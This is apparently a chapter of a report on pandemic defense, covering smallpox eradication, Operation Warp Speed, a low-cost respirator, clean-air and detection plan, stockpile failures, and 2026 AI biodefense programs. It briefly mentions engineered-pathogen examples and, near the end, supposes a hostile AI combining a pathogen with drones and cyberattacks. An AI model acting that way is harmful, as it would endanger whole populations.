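When the intensified program began in January 1967, smallpox was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million. The plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. The reasoning behind such a target is simple. If each patient would infect about five others in a population with no immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than

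1 − 1/5 = 80%

of people are immune.

Breman (2021) recounts in *Smallpox* that health workers in India and parts of Africa had given more vaccinations than there were people, but smallpox kept spreading. Some vaccinators had met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly. Also, no more than 10% of the vaccine supply in affected countries met WHO's standards in 1967.

WHO set up independent testing and helped laboratories make a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat. A new two-pronged needle cost half a cent and let each vial vaccinate four times as many people. A villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

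The biggest improvement was a change of strategy. Health workers in Nigeria found that they could stop outbreaks without vaccinating everyone, by finding each patient quickly and vaccinating the people nearby. Breman describes how this "ring vaccination" worked:

1. Teams searched village by village for people with the rash, and followed up rumors.
2. They isolated each patient at or near home, supplied food, and hired guards to keep watch around the clock until the scabs had fallen off.
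3. They vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, then the neighbors and all villages within five kilometers, using hand-drawn maps and household lists to find anyone they had missed.
4. They alerted officials in the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and in any place the patient had visited since.

The method suited smallpox because newly infected people stayed well, and could not infect anyone, for up to 17 days. By the time they became infectious, they were usually ill in bed, so teams had time to reach most contacts before the virus spread further.

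Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in the west and central African program were free of smallpox, though some were among the poorest in the world. Eradication was harder in India, where at one point 150,000 field workers were searching villages. Wars in Nigeria, Bangladesh and Ethiopia disrupted the campaign, and refugees carried the virus back into Bangladesh after health workers had eliminated it there. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

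Countries would stop vaccinating only if they trusted that smallpox was gone everywhere. WHO therefore sent 22 independent commissions to 63 countries, at least two years after the last known case in each. When one of the first commissions reached Indonesia in 1974, officials told its members that they could go anywhere, read any record and question anyone about the disease. Most other governments followed this example. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

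Governments have refused inspections like these for biological weapons. Health ministries accepted the smallpox inspections because they expected to pass and wanted the certificate, whereas an arms inspection offers a government little except the risk of an accusation.

### Cold War partners

The United States provided much of the campaign's money, and the Soviet Union provided most of its vaccine. The campaign needed more than two billion doses, and Manela writes that only the Soviet Union had the factories to make that many.

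Soviet officials at first objected that an American, Donald Henderson, was running the smallpox eradication program their country had proposed. They later told him they had checked him out and would support him fully. Henderson publicly credited them with the idea and raised problems with the quality of their vaccine in private. Both governments also had selfish reasons to take part. American officials told domestic audiences that fighting disease would help fight communism, and the Soviet Union wanted influence in international health.

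The United States and the Soviet Union could work together on eradication without trusting each other on anything else. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls that the two governments suspected each other of studying smallpox as a weapon while their scientists worked together. American suspicion was justified, because the secret Soviet weapons program did work on smallpox. States that could not enforce a ban on biological weapons still eradicated a disease together, probably because each could see the results for itself and benefited from them even if the other was cheating elsewhere.

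### The cost and the return

*Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988), in WHO's official history, gives the fullest accounting of what smallpox eradication cost. Between 1967 and 1979, international donors spent $98 million and the affected countries spent roughly $200 million, for a total of about $300 million, or $23 million a year.

Fenner and colleagues estimate that smallpox cost the world more than $1.35 billion in 1967. About $1 billion of this was the lost economic output of people who died, a figure they extrapolated from a study in India. Most of the rest was spent on vaccination, border checks and patient care.

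The campaign was a bargain even without the more speculative figures. A separate study estimated that protecting the United States from smallpox cost $150 million in 1968, including working time lost to vaccination. At that rate, US savings alone would have paid for the entire global campaign in two years. According to a frequently repeated calculation, the United States recovers its contribution every 26 days.

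Even so, Fenner and colleagues describe funding as barely adequate until the last months. Most countries and agencies lost interest after five or six years, and support fell again after the last case, before the commissions had finished their work. They write that the campaign's success often depended on lucky political developments. Several of them had helped run the campaign and had good reason to present it as a triumph, which makes their account of how close it came to failing more credible.

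### Why smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate

Smallpox had no animal host, and nobody carried the virus for years without symptoms. Almost everyone who could spread it had an unmistakable rash. One infection gave lifelong immunity, and one dose of a cheap, heat-stable vaccine protected people for years. Fenner and colleagues call this combination unique among human infections.

COVID-19 differs from smallpox in nearly all of these respects. People spread it before they feel ill, so a team vaccinating the contacts of known patients would always arrive too late. It also infects animals such as deer and mink, and immunity to it fades. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. That count understates the progress made, because the campaigns against polio and Guinea worm have cut cases by more than 99%.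 But someone designing a pathogen to cause a pandemic would be unlikely to give it the visible rash and two-week delay that helped contain smallpox.

So the methods would not always transfer to a new disease. The political achievement applies more widely. Dozens of governments, some of them at war, kept a joint program going for more than a decade for a benefit they could achieve only together.

### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

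Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020. The first volunteers received Moderna's vaccine on March 16. On May 15 the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department that aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use on December 11 and Moderna's a week later.

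Vaccine development is normally slow partly because each stage costs more than the last, so companies wait for good results before paying for the next one. They also do not make millions of doses of a vaccine that may fail. Operation Warp Speed used public money to remove much of this financial risk.

Advance purchases guaranteed companies a customer. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, if the FDA authorized the vaccine. With other companies, it also paid for trials and factories.

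Manufacturing vaccines before approval meant doses would be ready when trial results came in. If a vaccine failed, the government would have paid for doses nobody could use. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* describes early manufacturing as raising financial risk but not the risk of the product.

**Overlapping trials** saved several months. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that one company took three weeks, instead of the usual six months, to review its mid-stage results before starting a large trial. Every company that had begun a large trial by January 2021 started it before finishing its first small one. At least half started testing in people before completing certain animal studies, and relied on data from similar vaccines or ran the animal studies at the same time. All of them still collected early safety data from a small group first. The large trials of the first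 two vaccines found about 95% efficacy, with a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose.

**Backing several types of vaccine** protected Operation Warp Speed if one type failed. The program supported three types, with two vaccines of each. mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, viral vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself.

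| Vaccine | Type | Federal support announced by mid-December 2020 | Large US trial began | US authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Up to $1.95 billion | July 2020 | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $4.1 billion | July 2020 | December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | August 2020 | Never |
| Janssen | Viral vector | About $1.5 billion | September 2020 | February 2021 |
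| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | December 2020 | July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | About $2 billion | After January 2021 | Never |

A calculation with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose each type has a 70% chance of working against a new virus, and each vaccine of a working type has a 70% chance of success. Six vaccines of a single type would give about a 70% chance of at least one success, since they would all fail together if the type did. For two vaccines of each of three types, the chance is

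1 − (1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²))³ ≈ 95%.

HHS and the Defense Department had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO. Purchases continued, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* later put the total at about $29 billion.

Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for how quickly the vaccines arrived. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no federal money for development, and its partner BioNTech had funding from the German government. But Warp Speed had promised Pfizer a very large purchase, and Moderna, a much smaller company, could hardly have run a large trial and built up production as quickly on its own.

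### How many deaths the vaccines averted

The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented was published by Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022. They fitted a model of the virus's spread in 185 countries to each country's recorded deaths, then ran the model again without vaccines. They estimated from the difference that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths.

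The model's weak point is its scenario without vaccines, which assumes that people and governments would have behaved as they actually did. With many more deaths, people would probably have stayed home more.

John Ioannidis and colleagues reached a much lower figure in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They estimated that vaccination averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They combined estimates of how many people in each age group caught the virus, how often it killed them and how well vaccination protected them, using more cautious assumptions about the death rate and vaccine protection.

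The estimates differ so much that neither deserves much confidence as an exact number, though even the lower one is a very large benefit. But both cover all COVID-19 vaccines worldwide, including Chinese vaccines and others that owed little to Warp Speed.

### What Warp Speed could not do

The vaccines came too late to prevent the pandemic. By early February 2021, the virus had killed more than 2.2 million people worldwide, according to official counts. An eleven-month wait for a vaccine could be disastrous if the virus were as lethal as smallpox.

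Production was also slower than planned. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, against a goal of 300 million. GAO found shortages of trained staff and of factories that could put vaccine into vials. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, note that many countries waited years for enough doses. They cite an estimate that having the capacity to vaccinate another 1.5 billion people a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion.

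The speed also depended on earlier research, without which the same $13 billion would have saved much less time. All six companies had experience with the type of vaccine they used. One had done more than ten animal safety studies on its technology, and Janssen had used the same method for an Ebola vaccine with BARDA's support.

### What became of the capacity

Operation Warp Speed was funded with emergency money. The relief law of December 2020 gave BARDA another $19.7 billion for vaccines and treatments, available only until September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Warp Speed was part of the cycle of panic and neglect, though an unusually productive part.

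Some of the capacity that the government had prepared failed when it was needed. Since 2012, BARDA had supported an Emergent BioSolutions factory in Baltimore so that it could make vaccines in an emergency. In June 2020, HHS gave Emergent a $628 million order. Contamination at the plant then ruined about 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine, and the government ended the contract in 2021. Evidently, a government that pays for a factory in advance also needs to make sure that somebody checks it can do the work.

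Warp Speed's most successful technology, mRNA vaccines, lost federal support for political reasons. In May 2025 HHS revoked Moderna's nearly $600 million contract to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On August 5 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. HHS let a few contracts in their final stages finish and allowed other uses of mRNA in the department to continue. President Trump, whose first administration created Warp Speed, once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle," according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025).

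Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." He was partly right, since protection against infection faded within months and new variants evaded some of it. But protection against severe illness and death, which matters most in a pandemic, lasted considerably longer.

His proposed replacement would also be somewhat slower to develop. HHS said it would favor other vaccine types, such as whole-virus vaccines, which require manufacturers to grow the virus. GAO had noted that none of Warp Speed's three vaccine types needed this step, which shortened development and avoided the hazards of handling large amounts of a dangerous virus.

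Private companies still have their mRNA factories and staff, and other funders have replaced part of the lost money. In December 2025 CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases, agreed to put up to $54 million into a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. That is less than a tenth of the contract HHS had revoked. HHS caused this loss by deciding against the technology, while Congress kept BARDA's budget largely intact for 2026. The department could also decide against a vaccine that an AI had designed.

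### Paying for a threat nobody has seen

The smallpox campaign showed that states, including bitter rivals, can sustain a joint program against disease, and Operation Warp Speed showed that a government can move fast enough to use a new technology in an emergency. But smallpox had been killing people for centuries before the campaign began, and COVID-19 was already killing thousands a day when most of the vaccine contracts were signed, so neither case shows that governments will pay to prepare for a pathogen that has not yet appeared.

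Governments have good financial reasons to build vaccine capacity before a pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues used the record of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that future pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $800 billion a year. They then modeled a program to build enough spare capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. It would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterward, and its expected benefits would exceed its costs by more than $400 billion. A proportionate program in the United States alone would leave the country $47 billion better off than waiting for a pandemic and then building as fast as possible, so the country could benefit without first negotiating a treaty. The estimates are based on natural outbreaks and provide little information about engineered ones.

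The European Union has bought a small version of this. In 2023 the European Commission agreed to pay vaccine makers up to €160 million a year to keep factories ready to produce 325 million doses annually in a future emergency. That is less than one dose for each EU resident, and the arrangement remains untested in a pandemic. But the contracts cover several types of vaccine and do not specify a disease, so the EU is already paying to prepare for a pandemic without knowing which virus will cause it.

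## Respirators, cleaner air and early detection: a plan for under $1 billion

Even a vaccine that took only 100 days to develop would come too late against a fast-spreading virus. In China, the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected roughly 80% of the population within six weeks, according to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). His "four pillars" plan is meant to keep people alive and essential services running until vaccines or drugs arrive.

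Snyder-Beattie explained the plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1% to 3%, and his team thinks the plan could at least halve that risk. Its pillars are:

1. Personal protective equipment, mainly reusable respirators.
2. "Biohardening," which means making buildings safe to breathe in.
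3. Pathogen-agnostic detection, so that nothing spreads unnoticed for long.
4. Medical countermeasures, which scientists would develop once they know what they are fighting.

The Apollo Program for Biodefense listed similar technologies, but Snyder-Beattie gives priority to cheap, simple ones that factories could produce in huge numbers.

### Why the first three pillars need no prediction

Every pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest entry point to protect because their surface is about the size of a tennis court, roughly 10,000 times that of the eyes, and nobody can stop breathing for long. A filter stops particles because of their size and motion, regardless of their genes, so someone designing a virus can change its proteins to evade a vaccine but cannot easily make it pass through a good filter. Ultraviolet light damages molecules that all known organisms depend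 on, and genetic sequencing can detect a virus that no doctor has thought to test for.

Vaccines and drugs are more vulnerable to a clever attacker. Australian researchers added a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Soviet weapons scientists bred plague that resisted 16 kinds of antibiotics. Preparing for each threat separately is also expensive. After 2001 the United States spent over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A researcher later made horsepox, a similar virus, for about $100,000, a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favor.

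Snyder-Beattie therefore expects scientists to develop most countermeasures after an attack. He is hopeful about the long run because anything that copies itself needs working parts, and some molecule should be able to block them, as antibiotics do in bacteria. He calls this speculative and does not expect it to produce drugs on demand within the next few years.

### What the money would buy

Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three pillars could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

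| Pillar | Goal for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 30 million for US essential workers, ready to reach them within a day | Under $500 million, once |
| Buildings | A tested guide to protecting ordinary buildings with materials at hand | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Detection | At least a month's warning before most of the world would be infected | Under about $100 million a year |

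Over two years, the upper figures add up to

$500 million + 2 × $10 million + 2 × $100 million = $720 million.

The total is low partly because the goals are limited. The respirators would cover only the United States, and the second pillar would produce instructions rather than protect buildings. Detection would also have ongoing costs of up to $2 billion over 20 years.

The price of a respirator is the least certain number in the plan. It relies on elastomeric respirators, rubbery masks with replaceable filters, and budgets about $17 for each one, including storage and delivery. Snyder-Beattie's interviewer had paid about $50 for one. At that price, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion, more than the entire plan. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that very large orders, cheaper silicone and a simpler design could bring the price down to $10.

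If he is right, masks for all 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 billion. The masks should last 20 years in storage, according to tests so far, so the annual cost would be $170 million, less than 5% of the 2026 funding of ASPR, the US preparedness agency. Snyder-Beattie has elsewhere claimed only that such masks last more than ten years, but even then the annual cost would be less than a tenth of ASPR's funding.

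### How two masks become a 10,000-fold reduction

A respirator with a protection factor of 100 lets in one particle for every hundred in the air outside. If an infected person wears one that also filters outgoing breath, the two reductions multiply:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

Snyder-Beattie thinks this is enough to stop even measles. But many elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases unfiltered breath, which removes much of the second reduction. The model he recommends has no valve, and he says it fits about 90% of faces without training, though a beard can break the seal.

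Taking the mask off does more damage than a slightly poor fit. Suppose two people share a room and each has the mask off for 5% of the time. If they take their breaks at different times, one mask is always on, and the share of particles that gets through is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

which is still about a 900-fold reduction. If they take their masks off together to eat lunch, the share that gets through is

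0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05,

so the 10,000-fold reduction has become a 20-fold one.

A 20-fold reduction in the particles people inhale might still be enough to end an outbreak. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, a 20-fold reduction in infections would bring that down to 0.75, and the outbreak would shrink. But this assumes that infections fall in proportion to inhaled particles and that all the spread happens where people wear masks. People who take off their respirators to eat and sleep at home could still infect each other there. Snyder-Beattie suggests that in the worst cases power plant workers might have to live at the plant.

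He also argues that people would be much more careful with a disease that kills most of its victims than they were with COVID-19. That is plausible for the first weeks but harder to believe after four months. The masks collect condensation and make speech harder to understand, and he admits he has never worn one for a full working week.

### What trials of masks have found

Evidence from real workplaces is less impressive than the filter tests, and most of it concerns disposable respirators called N95s. In a 2019 trial in *JAMA*, Radonovich and colleagues assigned 2,862 American health workers to wear either N95s or ordinary medical masks near patients with respiratory illness. Influenza infected 8.2% of the N95 group per season and 7.2% of the medical mask group, so the better filter made no detectable difference. Staff in both groups could still catch the virus at home or from colleagues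 during breaks.

How long people wore the respirators seemed to matter in an earlier trial. MacIntyre and colleagues followed 1,669 hospital workers in Beijing for about a month and reported the results in 2013. Respiratory illness affected 17% of those in medical masks, 12% of those who wore N95s only for risky tasks and 7% of those who wore N95s for the whole shift. Most of these illnesses were minor, and the trial did not show a clear difference for influenza.

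Getting the public to wear masks is harder still. Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial of free masks, reminders and support from local leaders in 600 Bangladeshi villages. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9%.

Elastomeric respirators have at least proved practical in hospitals. When N95s ran short in spring 2020, Allegheny Health Network in Pennsylvania gave its staff elastomeric respirators instead. Chalikonda and colleagues reported that the number of workers who needed N95s fell by 95% within a month and that nobody chose to go back to N95s.

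None of these trials involved a disease that most people would expect to kill them. The trials support giving good respirators to trained workers who wear them throughout their shifts, but not Snyder-Beattie's remark that $50 million would mean "no more pandemics in Norway." That sum would buy about one mask for each Norwegian, and protection would still depend on people wearing them.

### Filtered and disinfected air

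Cleaner air has the advantage that nobody has to remember to put it on. In a room where the air mixes well, the level of airborne germs depends on how quickly something removes them. If ventilation replaces the air three times an hour and a lamp or filter does the work of *N* further air changes, the germs fall to

3 ÷ (3 + *N*)

of their previous level. Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that appears much safer for skin and eyes than older germicidal lamps, in a room-sized chamber into which they continuously released bacteria. In their 2022 results, the lamps did the work of 184 air changes an hour. By the formula, that leaves 1.6% of the bacteria, and they measured a 98.4% reduction.

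Tests in real buildings have also had some good results. Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of guinea pigs. The untreated air infected 35% of the animals, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. In a Cambridge hospital, Conway Morris and colleagues found the COVID-19 virus in a ward's air on all five days of testing before they switched on air filters, and on none of the five days when the filters were running.

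The number of human infections this prevents is much less certain. During a 1941 measles epidemic near Philadelphia, about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps caught the disease, compared with 54% in other classrooms. Later school trials did not repeat this result, possibly because children also infected each other on buses and at home. In a recent trial in four South Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues found 9% fewer respiratory infections with ultraviolet units running, a difference that could be due to chance. Lamps in the dining room also cannot prevent a nurse from infecting a resident at the bedside.

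Far-UVC lamps are scarce, and Snyder-Beattie does not think they could be everywhere within two years. For an emergency, he is more interested in triethylene glycol, a chemical that the natural gas industry uses in bulk. As an invisible vapor, it kills germs in the air, apparently by drying them out and damaging their membranes. In experiments in the 1940s, it reduced airborne germs by up to 10,000-fold. He expects a reduction of about 30-fold in an ordinary building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapor away. American factories already make enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space, but he wants more research on the effects of breathing it for months.

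### Improvised clean rooms

In most pandemics, people who stay home and avoid visitors do not need to purify incoming air, but they would if the pathogen could live outdoors. Of such pathogens, Snyder-Beattie worries most about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and they could infect people, animals and plants and persist in soil and dust. He thinks their release would have a 10% to 80% chance of being catastrophic. Many of the scientists who once hoped to make them now oppose doing so.

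A household would protect itself against such a threat by sealing the cracks in a room and using a fan to push air in through a filter. The slightly higher pressure inside would keep unfiltered air from leaking in. Laboratories already keep mice without working immune systems alive in rooms protected by plastic sheeting, filters and careful handling. About 60% of US houses have furnace fans strong enough to pressurize a room this way, and home insulation contains glass fibers finer than those in the first high-efficiency filters.

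This is by far the most speculative part of the plan. In rough early tests using only tape and towels, members of Snyder-Beattie's circle reduced the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team wants a method that would let untrained households achieve a 1,000-fold reduction for at least a week. It hasn't found one yet, and people might have to stay indoors for months or years. They would also need food while their crops were dying. For mirror bacteria, preventing anyone from making them is much more promising than relying on tape. The scientists' opposition has already reduced the danger, and Snyder-Beattie thinks it cut the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four.

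### Finding an unknown pathogen in sewage

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Coefficient Giving funds, uses metagenomic sequencing to search sewage from more than 20 places in the United States for any virus, known or unknown. It has also tried swabbing subway passengers in Boston. In one Missouri city, it found influenza C at about the same level as the much better known influenza A. Routine testing would have missed this because doctors rarely test for influenza C.

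The method is still slow to notice a new virus. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected the project to be able to detect one by the time it had infected 1% of the population, which he called "not very good." If infections double every three days, the time between that point and everybody being infected is about

3 × log₂(100) ≈ 20 days.

Detection at 0.1% would give 30 days, the plan's goal. (The real figures would be somewhat higher, since an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect.) But the extra ten days are expensive, because finding a virus that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as much sequencing.

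The warning is far more valuable against a virus that spreads slowly without symptoms, as HIV did for decades. If infections doubled once a month, detecting the virus when 1% of people had it would leave more than six months before everyone was infected. Hospitals would probably be the first to notice a fast, deadly virus, from the patients it made ill. Scientists in Wuhan had sequenced the COVID-19 virus within two weeks of the first known cluster.

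Testing sewage and travelers has already provided early warning of known viruses. In San Diego, Karthikeyan and colleagues found new COVID-19 variants in wastewater up to 14 days before clinics did. Wegrzyn and colleagues say a CDC program that takes voluntary nasal swabs from arriving air passengers reported two omicron subvariants 7 and 43 days before anyone else in the country. Both groups knew which virus they were looking for, which makes the task much easier. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's methods aren't fully pathogen-agnostic either, because its staff filter out most bacteria to see the viruses. They could miss a dangerous bacterium that resembled a common one.

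### Canada's emergency stockpile

Buying 30 million respirators would be simpler than maintaining them for 20 years. In 2021, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded in *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices* that long-standing problems with the federal stockpile, which dates from the Cold War, had left the public health agency less prepared for COVID-19 than it could have been. Some supplies had expired, and the agency did not track the age of others, according to CTV News' *Decades-long issues with PPE supply sent feds scrambling at onset of pandemic*. The agency also had no process for deciding how much to store.

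The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported on the stockpile again in October 2026, in *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026). The agency had written off more than 331 million Canadian dollars of expired or damaged supplies, according to Duggan and Morrison's *Encore des pertes, cette fois de 2 M$ dans la Réserve nationale* (2026). In December 2024, a freezer door left ajar had ruined drugs worth more than 20 million dollars. The agency took nine months to produce an action plan, and the auditors found that it still had not dealt with freezer capacity or the temperature monitoring system, according to paNOW's *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026). Another freezer then broke down and spoiled 2 million dollars of a treatment for a biological threat, though the agency says it had another treatment in stock.

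The freezers account for less than 7% of the write-off. Much of the remaining waste in Canada came from panic buying. The federal government acquired more than 4 billion items during the pandemic and used just over half. According to the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, by one count it was storing 64 million expired items, which had cost $150.7 million to buy and $20.1 million to store. The expired items were under 2% of what it bought, and any reserve will lose some stock to expiry.

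Ontario did worse. Much of its protective equipment had already expired when COVID-19 arrived. The province has since written off more than a billion items that cost $1.4 billion and begun burning expired ones, according to QP Briefing's *Ontario wrote off $1.4 billion of personal protective equipment, auditor finds* (2025). The radio station CJME reports that the province was still buying at its 2020 and 2021 pace, although demand had fallen far below that.

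Reusable respirators avoid some of these problems. They need no freezer, and one mask replaces months of disposable ones, so a warehouse has far fewer items to track. But over 20 years, the people who ordered them could all retire, and somebody will still have to test samples of the straps and seals, update the list of essential workers and buy replacements in the 2040s. Hospitals can use up older N95s before they expire, but they use too few elastomeric respirators to work through a stockpile of 30 million.

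Waiting for a crisis is still more expensive than preparing for one. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry found that the government wasted about £10 billion in its scramble for protective equipment, according to *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds* (McKeon, 2026). That is around £145 per person in Britain, enough to buy everyone more than a dozen reusable respirators at the price Snyder-Beattie hopes for.

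### Who has acted so far

Governments and private groups have started on parts of the plan, mostly on a small scale.

| Measure | Who | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators | BARDA | Paid for research behind the one-piece silicone model that Snyder-Beattie favors |
| Respirators | US Defense Department | Ordered a number of elastomeric respirators |
| Respirators | ProEquip, a Coefficient Giving grantee | Is working toward a stockpile for US essential workers |
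| Glycol vapor | US Environmental Protection Agency | Allowed emergency use of one product in Georgia and Tennessee in 2021 |
| Cleaner air | ASHRAE, a society of building engineers | Published a voluntary standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023 |
| Cleaner air | Belgium | Passed a law on air quality in public indoor spaces in 2022 |
| Detection | Nucleic Acid Observatory | Sequences sewage from more than 20 US sites |
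| Detection | UK Health Security Agency | Began a pilot that pools metagenomic data from hospital patients |

As of his 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie knew of no large government order for respirators apart from the Defense Department's. In 2026 his team was still looking for people to organize stockpiles outside the United States and to develop the clean room instructions. Finishing the whole package by the end of 2027 therefore looks optimistic, though a determined buyer could probably still meet the respirator goal.

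### What private money can and cannot replace

The respirators are the part of the plan that could most clearly be funded without Congress, since a few rich donors could pay the $300 million to $500 million. Coefficient Giving has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on biosecurity, most of it on prevention, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Protecting a billion essential workers worldwide would cost about $10 billion at $10 each. Philanthropists could afford that too, but far more of them would have to contribute.

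Private donors can lose interest as easily as legislators, and Coefficient Giving depends heavily on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. One member of Snyder-Beattie's team counts only about 160 people worldwide who work full time on reducing the most extreme biological risks. If a dozen of them changed jobs, several of these projects might stop.

Some parts of the plan also need public authority. A charity can leave a respirator on a power plant worker's doorstep, but it cannot order schools to close or decide that an odd genetic sequence in sewage justifies declaring an emergency. Regulators have to approve the cheaper masks for use at work and the vapors for use indoors. Vaccine factories and large clinical trials cost far more than the plan's budget, and the plan only allows time for them. Snyder-Beattie concedes that the plan might fail if an attacker combined a pathogen with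 nuclear weapons, or if a hostile AI used drones and cyberattacks alongside a pathogen.

Even so, the plan seriously weakens the claim that only AI can protect against the worst pandemics. For a virus that spreads from person to person, the essential equipment already exists, one country can buy it without a treaty, and private donors could afford it. It is reasonable to doubt that people would wear it properly for months, but a trial costing a few million dollars could settle many of those doubts.

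Switzerland shows that a government can maintain physical protection against a disaster that has not happened. Since 1963 Swiss law has required shelter space for residents, and the country now has places for its entire population, many of them with filtered air. Fear of nuclear war started the program, but the building code helped sustain it. Property owners paid for shelters when they built, so parliament did not have to fund the whole program from each year's budget. Governments could require air filtration in new schools and offices in the same way.

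## AI-based biodefense and what it still depends on

Respirators and clean air can keep people alive until a vaccine or drug arrives, but they don't make it arrive sooner. AI companies hope to shorten the wait, and in 2026 they began giving their models to people working on this. But if AI-based defense depends on public budgets and public consent, as stockpiles and treaties do, the record of neglect counts against it too.

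### Three efforts from 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine, in April 2026. A month later it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted organizations in any country free use of the model for defensive work. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity among the first partners. The company screens orders for synthetic DNA by what a sequence would do, which could catch a dangerous design that resembles no known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether the model can help it pick stronger candidates for medical countermeasures. CEPI, the coalition that agreed to help fund Moderna's bird flu vaccine, has access to the model for its 100 Days Mission, which aims to speed up vaccine development.

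The program also covers measures other than drugs. OpenAI's June action plan lists better respirators and clean-air technology among the things AI might help people develop. So far the partners have mostly described what they intend to try.

In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are contributing no cash. The government had not named a director, a site or a start date,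 or said how many years the £100 million is meant to cover.

Credits are valuable to a laboratory that would otherwise buy them, but no one can use them to pay nurses or repair freezers.

The third effort has produced laboratory results. Many drugs are proteins that attach to a target, and one that attaches to the right part of a virus can stop it from entering cells. Designing a new protein of this kind usually takes specialized software, but in November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do it by reasoning and writing code. Onava, a partner company, made 322 of the small proteins and tested them against five targets. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 35 of the proteins (10.9%) attached to their targets. When the models redesigned the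 parts of antibodies that grip their targets, 70% of 182 designs worked.

A hit rate of 11% is better than it sounds, because a laboratory needs only one good design. At that rate, testing 26 proteins gives about a 95% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.891²⁶ ≈ 95%.

Some targets are much harder. Only one design attached to TrkA, or about one in 64 if Onava divided its tests evenly. At that rate, a laboratory would need to test roughly 190 designs for the same chance of finding one that attaches. Onava tested more than 500 proteins in these two experiments, so testing 190 is manageable.

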